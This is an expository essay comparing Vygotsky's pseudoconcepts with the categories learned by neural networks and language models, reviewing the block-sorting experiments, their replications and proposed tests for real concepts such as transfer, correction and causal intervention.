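# Do Neural Networks Have Real Concepts or Pseudoconcepts?

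## The question and the terms it uses

A pseudoconcept is a grouping of things that matches the grouping a concept would give, but that a different kind of thinking produced. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky used the term for something he and his colleagues observed in the late 1920s and early 1930s, when they studied how children and adults form concepts. Vygotsky (1934), in *An Experimental Study of Concept Development*, a chapter of his book *Thinking and Speech*, gives the example of a child who sees a yellow triangle, has to find the objects that go with it, and picks out every triangle in the set. An adult who knows what a triangle is would choose the same objects. "Externally, we see a concept – internally a complex," Vygotsky wrote. He concluded that the child compares concrete objects by their appearance, perhaps with no idea of a triangle at all.

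The same doubt applies to artificial neural networks, especially language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These systems use words like "triangle" and "harmful" much as people do. They may apply the same rule that people apply, or a different rule that gives the same answers on the cases people commonly try. The question is which of these is true, for which words, and how anyone could tell.

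The question matters more for some words than for others. Geometry defines "triangle", so an observer can at least say what the right rule is, but nobody has a comparable definition of "harmful", "honest" or "fair". These categories are value-laden, meaning that to use them is partly to judge something good or bad, and people who share a language still dispute their edges. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment* that developers who want AI systems to share human values must first ensure that the systems share human concepts. They point to young children who believe that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same quantity into both. Such a child may care about fairness as much as an adult does, but the two will find it hard to agree on a fair division because only the adult has the concept of volume.

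### Complexes, concepts and extensions

In a complex, as Vygotsky used the word, concrete links between the members hold the group together, and the links can change from one member to the next. One child he describes said "kva" for a duck on a pond, then for any liquid, including the milk in the bottle, then for a coin with an eagle on it, and after that for round things that looked like coins. Each step has its reason, but no single reason covers the whole series. Vygotsky compared a complex to a family name: to find out whether someone is a Smith, one has to look into that person's actual relations, since no general property marks out all the Smiths. A true concept works differently. The thinker singles out one feature from all the others, and every member gets in on that same ground. (He distinguished five kinds of complex, of which the pseudoconcept is the last and the nearest to a concept.)

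Philosophers call the set of things that a word covers its extension. Vygotsky took a similar distinction, between what a phrase means and what it refers to, from the linguists of his day. "The victor at Jena" and "the vanquished at Waterloo" both refer to Napoleon but have different meanings. A concept and a pseudoconcept likewise have the same extension, at least among the objects used in the experiment, but differ in how their members are chosen. A child who goes by resemblance to the sample might leave out a long, thin triangle or include a triangle-like piece with a rounded corner, but the experimenter won't find this out if the set has no such pieces.

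Conversation does not reveal the difference either. A child and an adult understand each other because they have the same objects in mind, and Vygotsky thought this had misled other psychologists into believing that three-year-olds have every form of adult thought. He wrote that a pseudoconcept resembles a concept as a whale resembles a fish. But he expected the difference to show when someone has to do something further with the category.

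### How developers train a language model

A neural network turns an input into an output by means of a very large number of adjustable numerical weights. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide the making of a chatbot into two stages. In pretraining, the developers run the network over an enormous body of text, often trillions of words, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next,

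$$P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}),$$

and an algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error, which is larger the less probability the network gave to the token that really came next. The result is a base model, good at continuing a text but unreliable at following instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it further, or fine-tune it, on sample requests with suitable responses. Then they fine-tune it on ratings: people say which of several answers they prefer, or a program scores the answers, and the weights shift towards whatever scores well. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. It does not add a detachable filter to a neutral core.

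A recent commercial model was trained in much the same way. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the document that accompanies their release, Anthropic lists public web pages, public and private datasets and text from other models as training material. Anthropic then post-trained the models toward the values in a written constitution. It also employs crowd workers who, among other tasks, select the answers they prefer. A constitution can explain in words what its writers mean by harm, but no one can write that meaning directly into the weights. Training can convey it only through examples and scores, and an answer gets the same score whatever internal process produced it.

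None of this settles what the network has learned. Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", the inference that a system trained to predict tokens can only predict tokens. A training objective specifies what the network must achieve but not how, and a real grasp of triangles would be one way to predict text about them.

### Why language models invite the comparison

Vygotsky thought pseudoconcepts are so common in young children because of how children learn words. Adult speech has already fixed which things a word covers, and the child takes over that range without the adult's way of arriving at it: "the adult cannot transfer his own mode of thinking to the child." Because the child uses the adult's word, the child's own way of generalizing is hard to see. Vygotsky therefore valued experiments with invented words, for which adult usage offers no guidance. His colleague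 Sakharov (1928) had already remarked that a child absorbs many words while learning their content only in rudimentary form.

A language model is in a similar position. People who already had the meanings wrote most of the text it trains on, and to predict that text well the network has to put "triangle" where those people put it. Training rewards agreement with adult usage more consistently than any parent does. We should therefore expect the network's usage to match adults' whether it has the concept or only a look-alike, so fluent everyday use is weak evidence for either. Rane and colleagues make a similar point with an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "temporal stage of a rabbit", and everything the linguist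 can observe fits all three.

Wallis (2026), in *LLMs and the ZPD*, draws on Vygotsky for a broader claim. He proposes that text completion is a good model of what Vygotsky's circle called primitive thinking, which works with practices rather than symbols that stand for things. On this reading, a model that plays decent chess by continuing a written list of moves is completing a performance and need not have any notion of a bishop. The proposal rests largely on analogy, with chess and with a simulated robot that finds its way through a maze by recalling what came next last time. It still shows how easily Vygotsky's distinction can be applied to language models.

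The comparison has limits because a complex consists of links between concrete things, such as the blocks Vygotsky's children could see and handle. A model trained only on text has been exposed to the word "yellow" but never to a yellow object, so anyone who speaks of complexes in a language model must explain what replaces the concrete links. Some philosophers answer part of this worry by holding that speakers can borrow a word's reference along with the word. On this view, which Millière and Buckner trace to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a speaker can refer to something she knows almost nothing about because a chain of earlier uses connects her word to the thing. Perhaps a model's words refer in the same way, but this would only settle what "triangle" refers to when the model produces it and would leave open what rule the model uses to apply the word.

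Vygotsky regarded the pseudoconcept as a transitional stage, a complex that already contains the beginnings of the concept, and thought that talking with adults helps the child develop the concept itself. A child who has only a pseudoconcept at six may have the concept at fourteen. Whether more training does anything comparable for a network is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one category to another.

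### Representations

When a network processes a sentence, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. A representation is a pattern in this internal activity that the network produces in response to an input and that later steps can use. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the usual view, in which a list of a thousand numbers fixes a point in a thousand-dimensional space and a property such as furriness may correspond to a direction in that space. If $h$ is the list and $v$ is an arrow of length one in the furriness direction, the product $h \cdot v$ measures how far the point lies along that direction, and so how strongly the network represents the input as involving something furry. Once researchers have matched a direction or a unit to a property and named it, they call it a feature. Nobody programs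 features in. They form during training, and only for distinctions that help with prediction.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, connect the idea that networks represent features as directions with a regularity in earlier language models. Subtracting the numbers for "queen" from those for "king" gives a result close to "man" minus "woman", as though one direction stood for gender. The strong form of the hypothesis is that networks represent every feature they use as a direction. The days of the week are a counterexample, since some models arrange them in a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is hard to refute and therefore not very informative. Lee and colleagues want any such claim to specify the model, the layer, the data and the definition of the feature. Two studies of "gender" can easily concern different things,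 since one might examine the difference between "king" and "queen" and the other the gender a model associates with nurses.

Philosophers also require more of a representation than correlation. Millière and Buckner describe two common conditions: the pattern must carry information about the property, and the system must use that information to produce its behaviour. The first condition can be met without the second, because a network can contain information that it doesn't use.

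### Familiar and unfamiliar tests

Machine-learning researchers usually split their data at random, train a network on one part and test it on the other. This is called an in-distribution test, because the test items are new to the network but of the same kind as the training items. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of what such a test can miss. A network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, the moons are at the top left or bottom right, and the moons are smaller. The network could sort the pictures by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels. All three rules pass an in-distribution test, however many pictures of the same kind are added. An out-of-distribution test uses inputs that differ systematically from the training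 data. The position rule fails if the stars appear where the moons used to be, and the pixel-counting rule fails if the sizes vary at random. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that had learned to identify wolves by the snow behind them.

It is much harder to say what counts as unfamiliar to a language model, because its training text may include so much of what people have written. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, could not establish whether the test sets were in their models' pretraining data. They also object to the common practice of using one out-of-distribution test per task and inferring from a high score that the model has found a good solution. A model that copes with one kind of change will not necessarily cope with another.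 Moving the stars, for example, would reveal a model that relies on their position but not one that counts pixels.

Most people would say that a pupil who defines a haiku correctly and recognizes a few understands what a haiku is. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains why this is reasonable. People could in theory misunderstand a concept in a vast number of ways, but in practice their misunderstandings are few and structured. The paper writes $\mathcal{F}_h$ for the set of ways in which humans interpret a concept. A short exam works if every wrong interpretation in that set leads to a wrong answer on at least one question. A network's misunderstandings need not belong to $\mathcal{F}_h$, and if they do not, an exam designed for people can fail to detect them. Failed tests also need careful interpretation. Millière and Buckner point out that a system can have an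 ability and still do badly because of something incidental to the task.

### The kinds of evidence

Experiments with children and adults provide the standard of comparison. Some researchers give language models psychological tests and compare their answers with people's. Others change the surface of a question while keeping its meaning, or combine familiar parts in new ways. Researchers with access to a network's internals can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from the network's activity. They can also intervene by changing the activity or the weights to see how the output changes. Researchers have also applied several of these methods to moral and safety categories, where the right answer is harder to determine.

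## The block-sorting experiments with children and adults

In *An Experimental Study of Concept Development*, Vygotsky gave two reasons for not relying on definitions to test whether someone has a concept. A child may define a word well without having the concept, by repeating what an adult said, in which case the answer measures schooling and vocabulary more than thinking. A definition also explains a word through other words, and so leaves out how the child applies it to things, which Vygotsky considered the essential part. His experiments later showed that a person can also have a concept and define it badly. Adolescents who had solved the sorting problem and used the new word correctly often could not define it, and listed the objects it covered instead.

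Other psychologists had left out words and asked children to find the feature that several objects shared. Vygotsky objected that people use words to form concepts. *Vygotsky on the Development of Concepts* (Blunden, 2011) describes in detail how the German psychologist Narziss Ach had studied words and objects together. Ach used 48 blocks, one for every combination of four colours, three shapes, two sizes and two weights, and gave them invented names. "Gatsun", for example, meant big and heavy, and "fal" meant small and light. The names and categories were new to everyone, so adults started with no advantage over five-year-olds. But Ach taught participants the names before giving them the problem, so he could tell whether they had formed a concept but saw little of how they did it. Vygotsky and Sakharov gave participants the problem first and the names afterwards.

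### The procedure

The best-known version of their test has 22 wooden blocks in five colours and six shapes: triangles, squares, circles, hexagons, semicircles and trapezoids. The blocks come in two heights and two widths, and each has one of four nonsense words on its underside. Wide, tall blocks are labelled *lag*, wide, flat ones *bik*, narrow, tall ones *mur*, and narrow, flat ones *cev*. The labels don't depend on colour or shape, which are what most people notice first.

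The examiner mixes the blocks and turns over a triangle to show the participant the word *mur*. Depending on the version, the participant then tries to find the other blocks with the same word or sorts the whole set into four groups. After each attempt, the examiner turns over one wrongly placed block to show its real name, and the participant starts again. The problem stays the same while the number of visible names grows. Vygotsky called this the method of dual stimulation because the blocks are the material to be sorted and the words are a second set of stimuli that the participant can use as a tool. The examiner watches when and how the participant begins to use the words.

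People can solve the problem by counting. Five colours and six shapes do not divide evenly among four words. Height alone gives two groups, and so does width, but together they give $2 \times 2 = 4$. A few people see this almost at once. Most have to work through several wrong ideas first, and Vygotsky was interested in those wrong ideas.

### From heaps to concepts

More than 300 children, adolescents and adults took part in the original studies, and Vygotsky arranged what they did into stages. In most of his examples, the sample is a yellow triangle. The youngest children make a heap, picking blocks by trial and error or taking whichever ones lie close together. The word means little more to them than "these here". Vygotsky called such groupings syncretic, meaning that the child mistakes a connection between impressions for a connection between things.

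The connections between blocks in a complex are real, but they vary. A child making an associative complex compares each new block with the sample, a yellow triangle, and accepts any likeness. The child might add a yellow circle for its colour, a red triangle for its shape, and perhaps another block for its size. In a collection the child looks for differences instead, and assembles one block of each colour or one of each shape, much as a cup, a saucer and a spoon go together. In a chained complex the basis for matching changes along the way. The child adds blocks with corners to the yellow triangle, notices that one is blue and adds other blue blocks, then notices that some of those are round and adds round ones. The last block may have nothing in common with the first. A diffuse complex rests on likenesses so vague that it has no natural limit. The child adds a trapezoid because it resembles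 the triangle, a square because it resembles the trapezoid, a hexagon because it resembles the square, and eventually a circle. The same can happen with colour, from yellow through green and blue to black.

The pseudoconcept comes last in this series. An example is the set of triangles a child picks by comparing each one with the sample.

Vygotsky thought that concepts had two roots. One was the complex, and the other was the ability to single out a feature and hold on to it, which he called a potential concept. A child who gathers all the tall blocks, whatever their colour or shape, gives height a priority that no feature has in a complex. But this may be only a habit of the kind seen in animals. Experimenters had trained hens to respond to a form or a colour, and the chimpanzees in Wolfgang Köhler's experiments treated a shoe, a straw and a piece of wire as sticks. To form a true concept,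 a person must abstract several features, recombine them, and use the word to direct the whole operation. With the blocks, this means attending to height and width separately and then understanding *cev* as "flat and narrow" wherever it applies. Vygotsky thought that people became able to do this in adolescence. An earlier study by F. Rimat, who used Ach's method, had also found a sharp improvement only towards the end of the twelfth year.

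Parents seldom notice this because, as Vygotsky argued, children learn from adults which things a word applies to. In support, he cited deaf children who had no spoken contact with adults, in whose language a single word could mean "tooth", "white" or "stone". This is weak evidence, since every language has words with several meanings. He also anticipated the objection that children always learn words with adult guidance, so an experiment with invented words might show only what they would do in a situation that never arises. He replied that adult guidance hides the child's own way of generalizing but does not change it. The inference from blocks to ordinary words depends on that claim, which the block experiments alone cannot establish, since a child might well sort unfamiliar blocks by loose resemblance but understand the word "dog" much better.

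### Correction and transfer

A person with a concept and a person with a pseudoconcept can build the same group, so the examiner has to watch how they respond to a correction. Suppose someone has put all the triangles with the *mur* sample, and the examiner turns over a green triangle to show that it is labelled *lag*. A person who was testing the idea that *mur* means "triangle" gives up the idea and removes the other triangles too. According to Towsey and Macdonald's *Wolves in Sheep's Clothing and Other Vygotskian Constructs* (2009), a person with a pseudoconcept removes only the green triangle and, if asked, says the others still belong together because they are all triangles.

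The test works because one counterexample counts against every member of a group that rests on a single reason, whereas removing one link from a complex does not affect the others. Eugenia Hanfmann and Jacob Kasanin, who studied the test in the United States and published a monograph on it in 1942, called this reaction one of the experiment's critical points. Towsey and Macdonald credit the remark to Vygotsky, but Blunden (2009), in *When is a concept really a concept?*, traces it to Hanfmann and Kasanin, whose words Vygotsky's translator had added as a note.

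The correction test also depends on reliable corrections. In the experiment, the names under the blocks are never wrong. Elsewhere, a case that doesn't fit the rule may be a mistake or a genuine exception, so someone who keeps the rule and sets the case aside may be reasoning well. Blunden makes the related point that conceptual thought often has to tolerate contradictions.

A second test is whether people can apply the words to other objects. Towsey and Macdonald used four glasses and four candles and asked which was *lag*, which was *bik*, and so on. Someone who understands *cev* as "flat and narrow" can find the *cev* candle, but having learned only which blocks go in which corner is little help. Vygotsky had reported that even adolescents who used a new concept without error on the original objects found it hard to apply when the same features appeared in different surroundings and proportions.

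### A replication in Johannesburg

Towsey and Macdonald tested 60 people in 2007, ten each aged 3, 5, 8, 11 and 15, and ten adults between 24 and 76. They filmed every session and asked the participants to think aloud. They told the younger ones that the blocks belonged to children in a foreign country and had funny names. Each person could earn up to 12 points each for understanding the task, the kind of reasoning used, and the reaction to wrongly placed blocks. They scored how participants described and named the groups separately.

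| Age group | Sorting score (% of maximum) | Describing the groups (out of 80) | Naming the glasses (out of 40) | Naming the candles (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 47 | 43 | 24 | 26 |
| 11 | 63 | 63 | 18 | 27 |
| 15 | 89 | 74 | 31 | 39 |
| Adults | 96 | 80 | 29 | 31 |

The sorting score rises by about 15 or 16 points from each age to the next up to age 11, then by 25 points between 11 and 15, where Vygotsky had expected the largest change.

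The individual sessions are more informative than the totals. One five-year-old insisted that two round *mur* blocks must be *cev* "because they are circles", although he could already see the names of five *cev* blocks, only one of which was a circle. A little later all 22 blocks were in the right groups, as if he had solved the problem, but he explained the groups by colour. When the researcher pointed to two blocks that did not fit this explanation, he switched to shape.

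An eight-year-old girl comes closest to Vygotsky's definition of a pseudoconcept. She formed the four groups correctly, but described the *lag* blocks as "big", the *bik* blocks as nearly the same size as each other, and both *mur* and *cev* as "all the same size". When she had to sort the blocks again, she could not reproduce the groups. Re-sorting is a useful check because the person has to produce the groups without the corrections that first led to them.

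One eleven-year-old had put the triangles with the *mur* sample, then turned one over and found it was *lag*. She moved all the unturned triangles to the *lag* group, and seemed not to notice that the *mur* sample was itself a triangle. This fits neither of the expected reactions to a correction, because she moved more than the offending block but still sorted by shape. The highest-scoring child of that age tried 14 approaches, including sorting by number of sides, before he arrived at height and width. Most of the ten adolescents considered how a move would affect all four groups, although two seemed not to. All the adults did, and they stopped themselves when an idea would work for only one group. Towsey and Macdonald found no pseudoconceptual reasoning in any adult.

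It is unclear how much these results confirm. The children attended private schools in wealthy suburbs, and the adults all worked for a financial services company in jobs that required mathematics and judging risk. Each age group had only ten people, and Towsey and Macdonald did not follow any child from one stage to the next. The scoring is a more serious problem. Participants gained points for reasoning in ways that the theory ranks as more advanced, so the rising total shows that older people do better on Vygotsky's scale, but not that the scale describes separate kinds of thinking. Towsey and Macdonald also use "pseudoconceptual" very broadly. They apply it to a three-year-old who removed an orange circle from two blue ones because it was "not the same", although that grouping does not match any concept an adult would have used.

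On the transfer test, a person who assigns four names to four glasses at random will get one right on average, which would be 10 of the 40 points if each correct name earned one. The eight-year-olds did much better than that, and on the glasses they did better than the eleven-year-olds. The reason may be that the glasses and candles did not vary in colour and shape, which distract people from height and width. Towsey and Macdonald suggest that this helped both groups, and that adults could mistake the children's success for real conceptual ability. Leaving out these misleading features made the transfer test easier than the original task. A harder test would have included a tall red glass and a flat red glass.

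### Adults who do not fit the sequence

The Johannesburg adults look less typical beside a larger Russian sample. Petukhova and Kovyazina (2021), in *The Vygotsky–Sakharov Method for Concept Learning*, gave a 25-piece version of the test to 150 healthy adults aged 18 to 45, recruited through Facebook. Of these, 111 solved it and 39 did not. Both groups produced heaps and complexes. Across the whole sample, 24% gave syncretic responses, 18% made collections and 12% made diffuse complexes. The researchers had wrongly predicted that people who solved the problem would show none of these. Diffuse complexes were, however, far more common among those who failed (46%) than among those who succeeded (1%).

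Two women in the study show how little can be concluded from a single response. One arranged the pieces into groups that could each form a picture, such as a house or a fir tree. Vygotsky would have classed these groups as heaps. The other sorted every piece correctly but said only that it seemed right to her, and an examiner who stopped there would have recorded a guess. When the experimenter asked for more, she thought for about five seconds and stated the rule.

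Some of this would not have surprised Vygotsky. He wrote that forms of thinking from different periods exist side by side like geological strata, and that adults often think in complexes, especially in everyday matters. Prototype theory, a later account in which people judge category membership by resemblance to a typical example, does not treat this as a lapse. Vygotsky's remark protects his theory but also weakens it, because if an adult who has concepts may still make a heap, then a heap shows only how someone approached this problem on this occasion, not what stage they have reached. The Russian adults also did not show all the forms of thinking he described, since none of them made an associative or a chained complex.

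Children do not fit the sequence well either. In *Intellectual Development of Elementary Schoolchildren and Their Performance on the Vygotsky—Sakharov Method*, Vucicevic and Shumakova (2020) tested 197 Moscow pupils and compared 143 of them by age, 83 at about seven and 60 at about nine. Most of the answers did not fit Vygotsky's categories. Only 34 of the 143 children understood the principle by the end, and 125 paid little attention to the nonsense words. Some explained that you could add any figure to a group if you wrote the word on it. This fits poorly with a theory in which the word guides the formation of the concept. Unlike in the original test, however, the children learned after each choice whether it was right, which may have encouraged them to guess and check.

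Vucicevic and Shumakova also compared the children with the highest and lowest scores on Raven's matrices, an intelligence test that consists of visual patterns with a missing piece. All eight high-scoring nine-year-olds grasped the principle, but only one of the eight low-scoring nine-year-olds did. They also review an older study by Semeonoff and Laird, which found a correlation of 0.54 between the block test and the matrices. Age alone therefore doesn't explain who grasps the principle, and what looks like a change in the kind of thinking may partly be a difference in general reasoning ability.

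Some of the groupings Vygotsky described clearly occur, especially collections, but the evidence that everyone passes through them in a fixed order is poor. A quarter of healthy adults failed a test that supposedly requires only what adolescents can do, so failure is also harder to interpret than the theory suggests. Researchers who give such tasks to a machine need the adult failure rate for comparison.

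### Everyday and scientific concepts

The block experiments concern the difference between a pseudoconcept and a true concept. In his book's next chapter, *The Development of Scientific Concepts in Childhood*, Vygotsky distinguished concepts by how people acquire them. A child forms the everyday concept "dog" from experience with dogs, but learns a scientific concept from a teacher, through a definition and other concepts. *Vygotsky and Education* quotes him as saying that a scientific concept has "a place within a system of concepts". A pupil who learns that mammals are animals that feed their young on milk can apply the word to species she has never seen, because she starts from other ideas rather than from examples.

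Blunden (2009), in *Vygotsky held that scientific concepts are one of many types*, argues that everyday concepts are not the same as pseudoconcepts and that scientific concepts are only one kind of true concept. He points out that Vygotsky's later chapter never mentions pseudoconcepts and that the earlier one never mentions everyday concepts. An adult with no training in zoology still has an everyday concept of a dog, and it can be a true one. Vygotsky is partly responsible for the confusion between scientific and true concepts, since he explains "scientific concepts" in brackets as "true concepts" at the start of the later chapter. On Blunden's reading, he chose scientific concepts as the clearest example of true concepts because schools teach them openly and anyone can trace their history, but he could also have used religious, artistic or political concepts.

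Teaching a concept does not guarantee that pupils acquire it, either. Vygotsky rejected the idea that pupils take over academic concepts ready-made. In a passage reprinted in *Vygotsky on Language and Thought*, he warned that a teacher who tries to hand concepts over directly gets "empty verbalism", in which pupils repeat words that simulate knowledge. He had the same worry about definitions. It applies fairly strongly to a language model, which has been trained on almost every definition a pupil could learn.

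### The dispute over what a pseudoconcept is

The Soviet psychologist Vasily Davydov, whom Blunden quotes at length, thought that the block experiments had failed at their main purpose. Davydov argued that people form concepts and pseudoconcepts in the same way, by finding features that the objects share, whereas Vygotsky claimed that the two involve different mental operations. One person sees the shared feature in the concrete block and another holds it in mind separately, but the content is the same. If a concept is no more than this, Vygotsky had kept the view he set out to attack, that concepts are lists of common features.

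Blunden accepts much of this. Someone who works out that a nonsense word means "red and square" has shown attention, memory and logic but, in his opinion, has not yet formed a concept. He defines a true concept as a solution to a problem in a community's shared life, which the community preserves in a word and passes on. His example is the moon, a concept that covers the body that raises the tides, the measure of the month, the light of romantic evenings and the satellites of distant planets. Nobody could form this concept by listing the visible features they share. An invented word could become a concept only if people began to use it for their own purposes, in connection with other concepts. Blunden therefore thinks the block experiments reveal only what comes before concepts.

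This interpretation of Vygotsky is open to doubt. Vygotsky wrote that the adolescents in his experiments began to use true concepts, and he treated solving the block problem as a case of concept formation. Blunden himself admits that Vygotsky was "far from consistent". As a proposal about concepts, it also gives up the one setting in which an observer knows the right rule and can watch a person adopt it or drop it. Hanfmann and Kasanin use a narrower criterion that is easier to apply. They consider a person's approach conceptual if a single principle governs the whole group of blocks and a counterexample overturns that principle.

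By Hanfmann and Kasanin's criterion, the best-performing adults in Johannesburg had a concept of *cev* if they worked out the rule, applied it to all 22 blocks and would have abandoned it had one block been out of place. By Blunden's criterion, none of them had the concept, because the word had no use outside the experiment, though he grants that those who found the answer by counting were using concepts they already had.

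## What would make a network's category a real concept

An examiner can apply Hanfmann and Kasanin's criterion in one sitting to someone who talks and moves the blocks. Neural networks are harder to assess because a network can get every familiar case right using a rule that nobody intended, and its score does not reveal which rule it used.

### Two rules with the same score

Suppose developers train a network to identify *murs*, the tall, narrow blocks in Vygotsky's test. In the training set, every mur happens to be a triangle, and no other block is. The network could learn to pick out tall, narrow blocks or triangles. Either rule scores 100% on the training blocks and on any test blocks from the same source.

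To put this generally, call the two rules $f$ and $g$, and let $P(x)$ be the probability that an input $x$ turns up in the data. If $f(x) = g(x)$ for every $x$ with $P(x) > 0$, then for any way $L$ of scoring errors,

$$\mathbb{E}[L(f(X),Y)] = \mathbb{E}[L(g(X),Y)],$$

where $Y$ is the right answer and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. More data of the same kind changes neither side. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, makes the same point in a footnote: the data settle what the best predictor does only for inputs that have some chance of occurring. What a network does elsewhere depends on such things as its architecture and its starting weights, which researchers call its inductive biases.

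Now take a new set in which shape has nothing to do with size, with one block for each combination of two heights, two widths and six shapes. Of these 24 blocks, a quarter are murs and a sixth are triangles. The triangle rule gives the right answer for the one block that is both and for the 15 that are neither:

$$\frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{1}{6} + \frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{5}{6} = \frac{16}{24} \approx 67\%.$$

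On the new blocks, the triangle rule finds one mur in six, and three of the four blocks it labels as murs are not murs. Its score of 67% is not evidence of a partial grasp of the category, because labeling every block as not a mur would score 75%. Mixing old and new cases makes the failure harder to see. If a tenth of the test blocks come from the new set and the rest resemble the training blocks, the triangle rule scores about 97%.

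Verb agreement in English is a real case of two rules that often give the same answer. A verb agrees with its subject, but in simple sentences the subject is often also the nearest noun, so "agree with the nearest noun" works too. The rules give different answers after "The keys to the cabinet", where the first gives "are" and the second gives "is". Millière and Buckner report that modern language models are sensitive to the grammatical structure in such tests. They also describe an experiment that closely resembles the one with the murs. Researchers trained models only on text in which the subject and verb were side by side, so both rules fitted everything the models had seen, yet the models still made verbs agree with distant subjects. A good score may leave open which rule a network has learned, but it doesn't follow that the network will learn the wrong one.

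Even with the new blocks, a rule about proportions, such as "much taller than it is wide", could agree with the height-and-width rule on all 24 blocks and differ only on a giant or miniature one. No finite test excludes every rival rule, whether the learner is a network or a child. Researchers can design a test to exclude particular rivals, but they have to think of those rivals first.

The triangle rule is also not a pseudoconcept in Vygotsky's sense, because it is a single rule, though the wrong one. A pseudoconcept is a kind of complex, and a complex has no single rule behind it. A network that uses "mur" correctly in training may have learned the intended rule, a different rule, or a set of local similarities with no single rule behind them. Evidence that it didn't learn the intended rule does not show which of the other two it learned.

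### Four marks of a concept

A concept should still be applied correctly when superficial features change. This criterion comes from Vygotsky, who explained that a complex might fail it because objects enter a complex with all their features on an equal footing, so a change in any feature can matter. Someone with the concept "mur" has singled out height and width and can ignore the rest. Vygotsky's adolescents eventually learned to apply a new concept in different concrete surroundings, but had much more trouble with situations they could only think about in the abstract, so passing one such test does not guarantee passing a harder one. The criterion also presupposes that the tester knows which features are superficial. This is easy to tell for the colour of a mur, but deciding whether it matters who makes a harmful request already requires a judgment about harm.

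The requirement that a concept can be recombined with others comes mainly from philosophy. The British philosopher Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint in a 1982 book. It holds that someone who can think that $a$ is $F$ must also be able to think that $a$ is $G$ or $H$, and that $b$ or $c$ is $F$, for any other things and properties they have an idea of. Someone who can think "this block is a mur" and "that cup is red" should be able to think "this block is red" and "that cup is a mur". A response that works only as a whole, like a parrot's greeting, does not meet the constraint. Philosophers disagree about how strict it should be. *The Generality of Particular Thought* objects to two arguments for Evans's strong version and defends a weaker one. The strictness affects testing, because one missing combination counts against having the concept on a strict reading, while a looser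 reading allows some gaps.

Animal research suggests a minimum requirement for having a concept. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) draws on work by the philosophers Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels on the parrot Alex. Irene Pepperberg had tested whether Alex could say in what respect two objects were the same or different, including objects and colours new to the test. Newen and Bartels concluded that to have the concept of one colour, an animal needs at least a contrasting colour and two contrasting properties of another kind, such as two shapes, which it can combine with the colours. This requirement is related to Vygotsky's idea that a scientific concept has a place in a system.

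The requirement that a correction change the whole category comes from the block test. Boge cites a similar requirement from the philosopher Andy Clark, who in 1993 held that having a concept takes more than applying old knowledge to new cases. The system must also be able to adapt its way of solving the problem when a new kind of case calls for it. It is less clear what counts as correcting a network. A user can correct a chatbot in conversation, which doesn't change its weights, or developers can train the network on the corrected case, which does. After such training, the useful evidence is how the network classifies cases that nobody corrected. If it had been calling triangles "murs" and developers train it on one flat triangle with the right name, its answers for other triangles should change too, while its answers for unrelated blocks should stay the same.

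The last mark of a real concept is that it produces the answer inside the system. Vygotsky already had this idea, but he could only infer how a person reached an answer from what the person did and said. Researchers can check whether a network uses what it represents. Freiesleben's test is to remove or manipulate the relevant part of the network and see whether this changes what the concept does in the prediction. Without this mark, a large enough table of answers could pass every other test. Millière and Buckner describe Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which holds intelligent conversations by looking up each exchange in a giant database. The example shows why behaviour alone is not conclusive. Language models do not work like Blockhead, since they produce text that was not in their training data and they can memorize only a limited amount.

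Even an intervention can leave it unclear what a pattern of activity represents. Suppose researchers find a pattern that responds to the training murs and makes the network say yes. It could represent murs or triangles. Many philosophers would decide by asking what evolution or learning selected the pattern to track. Millière and Buckner use the example of a frog whose nerve cells respond to flies and occasionally to bees. On this view, responding to a bee is an error because evolution selected the response for catching flies. But in the training set, tracking murs and tracking triangles gave the same answers, so the history of selection can't settle which one the pattern represents. The developers' intention might, but it would establish what the pattern is supposed to do, not what it does. Researchers would still have to look at cases where the two rules give different answers.

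The table sets out what each candidate would do with the blocks.

| Test | Height-and-width rule | Triangle rule | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network meets a tall, narrow square | Calls it a mur | Rejects it | Depends on what it resembles |
| A flat, narrow triangle turns out to be a *cev* | Had never called it a mur | All triangles lose the name | Only that triangle loses the name |
| A user says that every mur is hollow | Treats tall, narrow blocks as hollow | Treats triangles as hollow | Treats some members as hollow, perhaps not others |
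| Researchers erase the network's internal trace of height | Answers change | Answers stay the same | Some answers may change |

These predictions assume that a network fits only one of the three cases. A real network could mix them, for example by using the height-and-width rule for most shapes and a special habit for triangles.

### Proxies, computations and non-human concepts

Boge thinks that networks have something less than concepts, which he calls functional concept proxies. Part of a network is a functional concept proxy relative to a set of tasks $T$ if it plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task in $T$, but not in at least one task outside $T$. Vygotsky's idea also describes a match that holds within a range, but Boge's is broader because it does not specify what produces the match. The triangle rule is therefore a proxy for *mur* on the training blocks, although it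 is not a complex. Boge grants that even an automatic door with an electric eye presumably has a proxy for "person", but engineers put that one in, whereas networks develop theirs in training.

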